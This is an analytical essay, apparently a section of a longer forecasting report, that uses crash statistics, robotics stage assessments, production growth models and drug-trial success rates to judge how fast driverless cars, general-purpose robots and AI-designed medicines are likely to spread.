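Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Americans died at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in 2024. If a driverless car has the same rate r, the expected number of deaths in n miles is r × n, and the chance of no deaths at all is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

The company needs to drive far enough that a car as dangerous as a human driver would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

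n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / 0.000000012 ≈ 250 million miles

The RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated 275 million miles in 2016, using a slightly lower death rate. A hundred cars running day and night, averaging 25 miles per hour, would take more than eleven years to drive 250 million miles.

Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering the distance without a death.

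Waymo's driverless cars passed 300 million miles in October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). That would be far enough to compare their death rate with the national rate for human drivers if nobody had died, but at least two people have died in crashes involving the cars. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 525 million miles. In both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo car, but leaving out crashes that other drivers caused would be unfair, because the human rate includes them. The national rate is also a rough standard for Waymo, since it covers country roads and freeways as well as city streets. Waymo itself says it has not driven enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

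Less severe crashes happen more often, so a company can measure them sooner. The rates for injuries in this table are Waymo's estimates for human drivers on surface streets in its own cities:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

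All these calculations treat the car as unchanging, but companies keep updating the software. Waymo pools the miles from every version because splitting them by version would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable if updates only make the cars safer.

### The latest crash comparisons

Waymo compared its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 with police data on human drivers in the same areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance could affect the result, but even if Waymo's true expected number were 9, the reduction would be about 85%.

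IIHS independently reached a similar result in July, which makes Waymo's study of its own product easier to trust. Its researchers took federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

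IIHS's results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The researchers also had to guess which crashes people would report. This may have made Waymo look worse than it is, since drivers don't report around half of all crashes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that Waymo did not offer driverless freeway rides during the IIHS study. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways, so the November ban contradicts neither result. The Inquirer adds that empty cars lower the injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo gives a good answer to most of this objection, replying that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board and that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%.

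Any effect of driverless cars on national road safety is still too small to see. Waymo's total driverless mileage to date is less than 0.01% of the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2022.

### Technology or rules

The delay up to 2020 was mainly technical. If rules had caused most of it, services should have started much earlier in places with loose rules. Arizona's governor welcomed self-driving tests in 2015, and the state required no special permit like California's, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service there until 2020. Texas passed a permissive law in 2017, but Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024. In 2026, Tesla had about 20 unsupervised cars under the same Texas rules, and Musk said it was waiting for better software before expanding.

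Since then, rules have mattered more. San Francisco got its service about two years after Phoenix, and California did not allow Waymo to charge for driverless rides around the clock until August 2023. Permits explain only part of that gap, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers there have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile as in Phoenix. The effect of rules is clearer in New York, where state law has long required a person in the driving seat. The city was not among Waymo's 13 metropolitan areas in September.

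Waymo stopped freeway rides partly because of regulation and partly by choice. California's order applied only within the state, but Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. No order required this, which suggests that Waymo doubted its software, or at least feared another incident.

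Comparing states cannot rule out a national cause, such as public opinion. In *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT said that people will want driverless cars to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. If so, companies in every state had reason to wait until well after their cars became as safe as human drivers, whatever the local law.

### The forecast for 2030

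Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030. The present share is probably about 1%. Lyft provided 828 million rides in 2024. If that was 25% to 30% of the market, Americans take around 3 billion ride-hailing trips a year, or 58 million a week. Waymo's half a million weekly trips are 0.9% of that, and Tesla adds very little.

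Reaching 20% by the end of 2030 would take a little over four doublings in four years, or one every 11 months. Waymo's last doubling took about 19 months. At that pace the share would be only about 5% by then, even if the ride-hailing market did not grow. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and lists 15 more American cities as its next markets, so growth could speed up again. But the experts' forecast now looks too high, unless Tesla or another competitor also starts to expand quickly.

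## General-purpose robots

A driverless car has to avoid touching things, but a robot that cooks or packs boxes has to touch them in the right way. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) give the example of a robot 10 centimetres off course, which can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass.

A general-purpose robot would do many kinds of physical work, including tasks nobody trained it for. Many companies hope to build one as a humanoid, a robot shaped roughly like a person, though two arms on a wheeled base could do much of the same work.

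### Measuring progress without a trend line

Software forecasters can extrapolate from METR's time horizons, but roboticists have no measure that goes back as far and is as widely accepted. One reason is that robot tests are expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that a lab needs either large-scale simulation or real hardware, which someone has to reset after each attempt. A lab that tested a physical robot as many times as METR tests an agent would need more than 1,300 resets.

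Tournaments need fewer trials. In RoboArena, volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs, and *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* explains that the results give each program an Elo rating, like a chess player's. But Elo ratings only rank the programs against one another, so the programs could all improve without the ratings showing that one can now clean a kitchen.

Forecasters can instead choose particular tasks and judge how close robots are to doing each one commercially. Rivière and Denain did this for Epoch AI in February 2026. They looked at 14 tasks, judged whichever robot did each one best, and used five stages:

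1. Early research: robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. Significant limits in the lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. Validated in the lab: robots have most of the required abilities and are reasonably reliable in controlled settings.
4. Pilot: robots do the task in the real world, within a small area or a narrow role.
5. Production: companies sell or use the robots commercially, and the robots have proven their economic value.

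Six of the tasks show the range:

| Task | Stage | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production | Over 99% | Close to human |
| Sorting parcels | Validated in the lab | About 95% | A quarter of human speed |
| Folding laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% for T-shirts, 75% for jeans | A fifth of human speed for towels, a tenth or less for jeans |
| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in the lab | No robot has tried the whole task | 27 seconds per plug in an easier test |
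| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | No robot has done it | Unknown |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Unclear | 40% to 60% of human speed on single dishes |

The evidence behind these figures varies. The warehouse picking number comes from interviews with roboticists, and the parcel number comes from an hour of unedited video by the robot's maker, Figure. In the easier cable test, a robot inserted four kinds of rigid plug every time, but the ports were easy to reach. Flexible cables are harder because they twist and sag, but the Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids connect them to battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed.

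The furniture robot, built at Berkeley, held planks in place while a person drove in the screws. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and one of the most capable cooking robots relied on people to peel and cut the ingredients.

Even a low error rate adds up over many items. A robot that folds each item correctly 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of folding 20 items without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 98%. How reliable a robot needs to be also depends on the task, since a badly folded T-shirt does little harm but a dropped pan of boiling water can injure someone.

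Speed matters less, because robots don't need to rest. A robot that works at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day does almost seven hours of a person's work.

### Why transfer is the main limit

Transfer is a robot's ability to handle objects, places and tasks it was not trained on. Rivière and Denain consider it the main bottleneck. Amazon's warehouse robots need little of it because the company designs the buildings around them and keeps people out of the way. A home robot would need more, because a home changes whenever someone buys a new pan or moves the sofa.

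Videos of robots seldom show them applying a skill to new objects or settings. A robot from the company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door with a key, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned that particular lock. A robot that can only repeat a single movement has few uses, because factories already have cheaper machines for that.

Engineers usually train these robots by demonstration. A person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model learns to imitate the movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that such a robot might fail if the table, lighting or sock is different. Each step towards handling more variety seems to need about ten times as much data.

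Physical Intelligence also has some of the best evidence that transfer is possible. It trained a model on data from about 104 homes and says the robot could then tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen, though often not on the first try. The model did nearly as well as one trained in the test homes. A later model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

Both are foundation models, which learn from a broad range of data before engineers adapt them to a task. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models each trained for a single task, in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. The broadly trained model did as well or better on nearly every task.

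### Results since February 2026

In April, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the failure rate of robots on household tasks at roughly 88%, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Companies choose which tasks they show, so the Index's figure is probably a better guide to what would happen in an ordinary home than the 95% success rate on T-shirts.

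EgoScale, a February 2026 paper cited by the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners, found that robots improve predictably as their models train on more data. If this holds for many tasks, roboticists may get the trend line they lack. Also in 2026, Anthropic tested whether language models could supervise a robot's control program by stepping in when it was about to fail. Supervision still made results slightly worse overall, but the strongest language models helped with tasks that the control program could not do alone.

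The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, saw much less progress. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) writes that by the summer no lab had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, and no one had plausibly shown one that could carry a parcel from a van to the inside of a front door.

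### Forecasts from training data

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) expects the speed of progress to depend partly on high-quality training data. Little such data exists for robots. Cathay Innovation's *Robotics & Physical AI 2026 Sentiment Survey* (2026) estimates that the world has about 300,000 hours of data on robots handling objects. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* reports that Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley describes a "100,000 year data gap" between robots and language models.

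Taken literally, 100,000 years is about 880 million hours, or 2,900 times the data robots have now. Reaching that amount would take 11.5 doublings, which would end around the end of 2037 if the data doubled every year, or in 2032 if it doubled every six months.

The weakness of this method is that nobody knows how much data a useful robot needs. Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of new data for most of the chores in Holson's challenge. Holson had expected some chores, such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter, to need a sense of touch, but the company's robots did them with cameras alone. But Brooks (2026) argues in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. If he is right, collecting more of it will not help much.

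### Forecasts by panels and individuals

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the LEAP panel has devoted one of its surveys to robotics. The panel's better-known question about artificial general intelligence covers only non-physical tasks, so the experts' median forecast of 2050 does not apply to robots.

In a Metaculus forecast, 112 people together gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Price is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the Unitree G1 humanoid already costs $13,500. The forecast depends mostly on what counts as "general-purpose" and as learning a task. A robot that learned many chores but failed at half of them might satisfy the question's wording without being very useful.

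In September 2025 Holson published a challenge of 15 chores for robots and predicted that the hardest would take a year or more. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. But Rivière and Denain put the robots' average success rate on these chores at about 52%, which is not yet reliable, so Holson was wrong only about when robots would first do them.

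Brooks has the longest public record. In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions, most of them in the form "no earlier than", and promised to score them every year until 2050. These are the main ones about robots that handle objects or work in homes:

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's view in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries parcels from van to hallway, in regular use | 2028 | Correct, scored 18 months early |
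| A robot helps old people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Correct, scored 18 months early |
| A robot gets around almost any US home, in a lab demonstration | 2026 | Not yet shown |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | Open |
| The same robot as an affordable product | 2035 | Open |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 | Open; Brooks also predicted this by 2040 |

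Brooks was right to resist the optimism of 2018, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the robot arrives in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score, and he judges the predictions himself. His prediction about hands is more useful because it also has a latest date. He has since predicted that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, which will be hard to score because people can disagree about what is pathetic.

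### Robots sold, working and worth their price

Makers usually state their targets as numbers of robots. Kiplinger's *Humanoid Robots Are About to be Put to the Test* reports that Tesla plans a production line for a million humanoids and that Hyundai plans a US factory for 30,000 robots a year. Agility Robotics built a factory to make 10,000 humanoids a year, but Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that it makes 150 to 500. According to Brooks, the head of one humanoid company has predicted that its robots will be in 10% of American homes by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, roughly 800 times world production in 2025.

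Market analysts, by contrast, have tended to forecast too few humanoids. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* expected companies to ship 1,000 in 2025. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) expected shipments to pass 10,000 two years later than they did. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) puts the number above 20,000.

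But only about 10% of those robots, around 2,000, went into real-world work, mostly in small trials. Buyers wanted the rest for research, data collection and entertainment. ABI's figure was therefore about a twentieth of the number of robots made, but half the number put to work.

The forecasts for later years also count different things:

| Forecaster | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | All humanoids shipped | 1.2 million in 2030 |
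| Berg Insight | All humanoids shipped | 26 million in 2040 |
| Interact Analysis | Humanoids shipped for real-world work | Over 700,000 in 2035 |

Fortune (2026) reported the first of these, and I-Connect007 reported the second. Interact Analysis expects large-scale commercial use only after 2032, and only if robots become reliable enough to repay their cost.

A robot may be sold for work before it can work unaided, because people still steer many robots remotely. Even a robot that works unaided may not be worth its price. Rivière and Denain calculate that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years if it replaced a weekly cleaner at $175 a visit. Figure's humanoid, which costs $130,000, would take over 14 years. Both estimates assume that the robot does everything the cleaner did.

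### From a working robot to mass production

If a company built a good general-purpose robot tomorrow, it would still have to make millions of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if funding is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers.

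The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Suppliers can expand, since reducers don't need the clean rooms or extreme precision of computer chips. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

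Batteries last two to four hours. In a factory this is manageable, because workers can swap the batteries of Boston Dynamics' Atlas in under three minutes, which takes up about 1% of its working time. Kiplinger reports that analysts at Bain nevertheless think power may be the problem that takes longest to solve.

Safety could delay home robots more. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a walking humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. Brooks notes that lighter robots would do less harm, but they are too weak to help an old person out of bed. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, which stays upright without power. TechRadar reports that an industry group is working on a standard for robots that work near people outside fenced areas. Interact Analysis considers the lack of one a key barrier. Without a standard, makers and insurers would also find it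 harder to judge who is liable when a robot injures someone.

### How long until there are 100 million robots?

Suppose that annual output starts at P and doubles every d years. Adding up everything made over t years gives a stock of

S = (P × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

and solving for t gives

t = d × log₂(1 + S × ln 2 / (P × d))

Let P be 16,000 humanoids a year in mid-2025, and S be 100 million. Denain and Rivière found that output had recently doubled every six months. Berg Insight's forecast implies growth of 63.7% a year, which means doubling about every 17 months. (I-Connect007 gives 16,000 as Berg's figure for 2026, but the growth rate only leads to 26 million in 2040 if the count starts in 2025.)

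| | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| Annual output at the end of 2030 | 33 million | 240,000 |
| Stock reaches 100 million | Early 2032 | Late 2041 |
| Annual output at that date | 139 million | 49 million |

The faster path is probably too fast. It requires more than twice the 2030 output that Denain and Rivière think would already take unusual luck to reach. They also call the recent growth anomalous, because it started from almost nothing and few buyers needed the robots for work. If output instead reached the middle of their plausible range, 7.5 million robots a year, by the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the stock would pass 100 million in spring 2034.

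A forecast that starts from the 2,000 robots that went into real work in 2025 requires three more doublings, which moves the two dates in the table to mid-2033 and early 2046.

Robots also wear out, but this matters little while output grows quickly, because most robots in use are new. One of Brooks's factory robots ran for 35,236 hours, or almost five years at 20 hours a day. If every robot lasted that long, replacing old ones would delay the slower path by only a few months.

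### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that advanced AI would make it much faster, in three stages. AI first directs human workers. Robots then replace those workers in factories that build more robots and more factories. Finally, microscopic machines take over construction, and the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks.

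Having AI direct human workers matters most for the lag, because it doesn't require dexterous robots. AI could design a robot with fewer scarce parts, plan the factory and guide inexperienced staff through skilled work. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings. If robot makers gained that much on top of their existing growth, they would be up to 20 months ahead on the faster path and almost five years ahead on the slower one.

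Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from data on US industry that an economy with no human labour could double its output roughly every year. Production of humanoid robots already doubles faster than that, but a small industry can buy its parts and machines from other industries, while a whole economy has to make its own.

These forecasts assume AI that can do the cognitive work people do, so their dates depend partly on the forecasts for automated AI research. The fully automated factories also need robots that can assemble complicated machines, and in February the best furniture-assembly robot could only hold planks.

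Even with better engineering, robots would still have to be tested, which takes time. By the same formula as for driverless cars, showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A company with many robots could run those attempts in days. Showing that robots rarely injure people would take far longer, and each major redesign might mean starting the tests again.

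Brooks objects that history does not support such speed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that technologies such as electricity and container shipping needed over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. But those technologies spread through firms that could wait to adopt them. During the Second World War, American fighter plane output grew 2.8-fold a year, up from 1.25-fold before. Synthetic rubber, which the United States had to develop almost from nothing, took four years despite government money and wartime urgency. AI could probably have shortened the research and planning, but workers would still have had to build the plants.

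## Protein structures and new medicines

Testing a new medicine usually takes years, much longer than testing whether a robot is reliable. In 2020, AI largely solved the famous biology problem of predicting protein structures, so there are now several years of evidence on how quickly a scientific capability leads to new treatments.

### AlphaFold and its database

Proteins carry out many of the functions of a cell. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that researchers have found about 130,000 different structures this way since the 1970s, less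 than 0.1% of known proteins.

Since 1994 the CASP contest has measured how well computers can predict these shapes. Every two years, teams submit predictions for structures that experimenters have found but not yet released. The main score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a team places close enough to their correct positions, and the judges treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners' average rarely exceeded 40. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold then averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. A forecast that extended the trend up to 2016 would have been far too low.

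In July 2021 DeepMind released the code and a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Andrei Lupas, who assessed AlphaFold 2 for the contest, predicted that it would change medicine, research and bioengineering. "It will change everything," he said. His forecast has no date, but economists have since measured some of the changes.

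### What changed in laboratories

Biologists kept determining protein structures by experiment after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited in the public Protein Data Bank between 2017 and early 2024, and found no slowdown after the release. Most of the later work was new, since over 60% of the last deposits used data collected after the release.

One reason is that the predictions are not always right. A comparison of about 100 structures found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a drug researcher may want its shape with a particular molecule attached. Hill and Stein add that scientists may prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

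AlphaFold soon changed how researchers determine protein structures in the lab. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from how the X-rays scatter. This is much easier if they can start from an approximate structure, such as the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar known structure than for those with one. By early 2024 the gap was below 10 points. When researchers used the shortcut for proteins without a similar known structure and reported their starting point, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

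AlphaFold also seems to have changed which proteins other biologists study. Before AlphaFold, only about 8% of the proteins in a large curated database had a structure solved by experiment. AlphaFold's predictions added little about these proteins but gave new information about the rest. Hill and Stein compared how fast the number of papers grew for solved and unsolved proteins, leaving out papers about structure itself. Research on the unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the solved ones, with the largest effects in 2024, towards the end of the study period. AlphaFold helped one team that studies zebrafish identify a sperm protein, Tmem81, as part of the machinery that recognises an egg, which the team then confirmed by experiment.

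The comparison assumes that research on both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. That is plausible but uncertain, because solved proteins had already received at least nine times as many papers on average. The estimate also only compares one group with the other, so it could reflect biologists switching proteins without doing more research overall.

Innovation Growth Lab (2025) studied 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures, and found a more favourable result. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the study suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel structures, and that clinical articles are twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2 as they are to cite typical structural biology research. DeepMind supported the study, though Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method.

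AlphaFold users submit 40% more novel structures, yet the total number of structures submitted has hardly changed. This is partly because novel structures are only some of the total, but probably more because the best laboratories adopted AlphaFold first. Hill and Stein cite research by Yu (2026), which found that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to use it. These researchers would probably have submitted more structures than their colleagues anyway. The figure for clinical citations has the same weakness, and a citation in a clinical article is still far from a treatment.

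Hill and Stein found no sign that AlphaFold had redirected early drug research. They used a database of experiments that test whether small molecules attach to particular proteins, and by 2024 saw no shift towards proteins whose structures had not been determined experimentally. The results are noisy, and drug companies leave much of this work unpublished. Knowing a protein's shape also does not tell a company whether blocking that protein would help a patient, and biologists may need years of further research to find out.

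### From a target to an approved drug

Drug developers first choose a target, usually a protein that contributes to a disease. They then look for a molecule that acts on it, improve the molecule, and test it in animals for harmful effects. If regulators agree, trials in people follow in three phases.

| Stage | Main question | Share of drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is the drug safe enough to go on testing? | About 52% |
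| Phase II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 29% |
| Phase III and approval | Does it work in a large trial, and do regulators accept the evidence? | About 52% |

The first figure is the middle of the usual range of 40% to 65%. The second is the current industry average, which BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* takes from the data company PitchBook. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods for designing molecules, reports that only about 7.9% of drugs that enter phase I win approval. Dividing this overall success rate by the first two rates gives the third figure, about 52%.

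The same review gives a median of 8.3 years for trials and approval, and 10 to 15 years from target to approval. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites an average of 10.5 years from phase I to approval. Averages are usually longer than medians here because a few drugs take a very long time. AI has not yet shortened these times across the industry. IQVIA (2026), a company that runs trials and collects data on them, found that development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade.

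### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

No AI-designed drug had won approval in the United States by October 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs' page *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so every count depends on how the person counting defines an AI-designed drug. The FDA's list, *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026*, showed 46 approvals by 9 October and included neither of the two leading candidates, rentosertib and zasocitinib.

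IntuitionLabs (2026) also reports that researchers at a cancer conference this year presented a count of 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Of these, 57 had not completed phase I, 52 had completed phase I but not phase II, and 8 had completed phase II. Under looser definitions, more than 173 drugs are in development.

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is probably the clearest case of a drug that AI discovered. Insilico Medicine's software chose the target, a protein that earlier drugs for the disease had not aimed at, and generated the molecule. This took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

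The phase IIa trial in China had 71 patients. After 12 weeks, those who took the highest dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air on average, while those who took a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that side effects were about equally common in all groups. The improvement is encouraging because patients with this disease normally get worse. But the 71 patients were divided among several doses and a placebo, so each group was small, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that lasts for years.

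Insilico gave the first patient in its phase III trial a dose on 9 September 2026, about five years after the first trial in people. The phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each. In Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company can find a candidate in 9 to 18 months, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish in September 2028, and approval could hardly come before 2029. The whole path would then have taken about nine years, of which AI's part took less than two.

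Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, should get an FDA decision much sooner. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date. In a direct comparison, 35% of patients who took zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% of those who took an approved drug with the same target.

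It is doubtful that zasocitinib is an AI-designed pill, though newspapers have called it one. Its developers began around 2016 with software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind, and another company's drug later proved that the target was a good one. The outcome of a forecast that the FDA would approve an AI-designed drug by the end of 2027 could therefore depend on whether zasocitinib counts.

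Other AI drug programmes have failed. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that a drug from Recursion Pharmaceuticals showed limited efficacy, that Exscientia stopped a programme after disappointing data from a competitor, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after a setback with its lead drug. Most drug candidates fail, so these failures are not evidence that AI does worse than other methods.

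### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) compared AI companies' drugs with the industry's. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 AI companies' drugs that finished phase I succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that finished phase II.

The phase I result is hard to explain as luck. If each drug had a 65% chance of success, the top of the industry's usual range, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 would be about 1%. The phase II result could easily be luck, since at the industry's rate of 29% there would be about a one in three chance of at least 4 successes in 10. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74% at the usual 95% confidence level.

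*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computing methods for difficult cancer targets, explains the difference between the phases well. Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. Phase II also tests whether acting on the target helps patients. AI has learned to design molecules that do well in Phase I tests, but the evidence so far does not show that it chooses better targets.

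Even the phase I advantage may be smaller than it looks. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI companies have worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would match each AI-designed drug with a conventional drug for a similar target.

### How much time faster discovery saves

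If AI speeds up only one stage of a process, the new total time is

new time = T × (1 − f + f/s)

Here T is the original total time, f is the fraction of that time spent on the stage, and s is how many times faster the stage becomes. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, discovery takes a third of that, and AI makes discovery ten times as fast. The new total is 12 × (2/3 + 1/30), or 8.4 years. Making discovery instant would save only another 0.4 years.

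The published figures give a similar result. Discovery usually takes about 4.5 years and trials and approval take 8.3, so discovery is 35% of the 12.8-year total. Rentosertib's discovery took 1.5 years, so s is 3 and the total falls to 12.8 × (0.65 + 0.35/3), or 9.8 years. Including the final animal tests, which these figures leave out, would make the saving a slightly smaller share of the total. If trials and approval take the average of 10.5 years instead, the total falls from 15 years to 12.

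Saving three years would matter a great deal to patients waiting for a treatment, but a higher success rate could matter more over the long run. Suppose drug companies start enough projects each year for 100 candidates to enter phase I. The next table compares making discovery three years faster with doubling the success rate, counting all drugs approved since the first projects began.

| | By year 15 | By year 20 | By year 30 |
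|---|---|---|---|
| Present time and success rate | 17 | 57 | 136 |
| Discovery three years faster | 41 | 81 | 160 |
| Success rate doubled to 15.8% | 35 | 114 | 272 |
| Both | 82 | 161 | 319 |

Faster discovery produces more approved drugs at first, because approvals begin three years earlier. Doubling the success rate produces a higher total from just before year 16, because it increases the number of drugs approved every year, while faster discovery only brings the whole series forward once.

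Companies could also use the time they save on discovery to start more projects. But at present success rates, 92% of the extra candidates would fail after entering trials, which take most of the time and money. Doubling the success rate would produce twice as many drugs from roughly the same number of phase I trials.

Phase II has the most room for improvement. If AI raised the phase I success rate to 87.5%, as in the results so far, and changed nothing else, about 13% of candidates would win approval. If it instead doubled the phase II success rate to 58%, 16% would win approval, and companies would spend less time on drugs that don't work. ProMarket reports that Boston Consulting Group concluded the net effect of AI on success so far is positive but modest.

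### Fifty years of biology in five or ten

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much bolder forecast in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei predicted that AI would allow biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the normal speed. That period begins only once there is AI that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can both analyse data and direct experiments. Amodei thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, but people will probably disagree about when it arrived.

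If progress means developing a single drug faster, a tenfold speed-up looks out of reach. It would cut development time from 12.8 years to less than 1.3, hardly longer than a single patient spends in rentosertib's phase III trial. If trials and approval still took 8.3 years, even instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

Progress could instead mean the number of discoveries. Many AI systems could work on different diseases at once, so biologists might make ten times as many discoveries a year, even though each drug would still take years to test. This version of the forecast is more plausible, but most of the resulting drugs would reach patients after the 5 to 10 years had ended.

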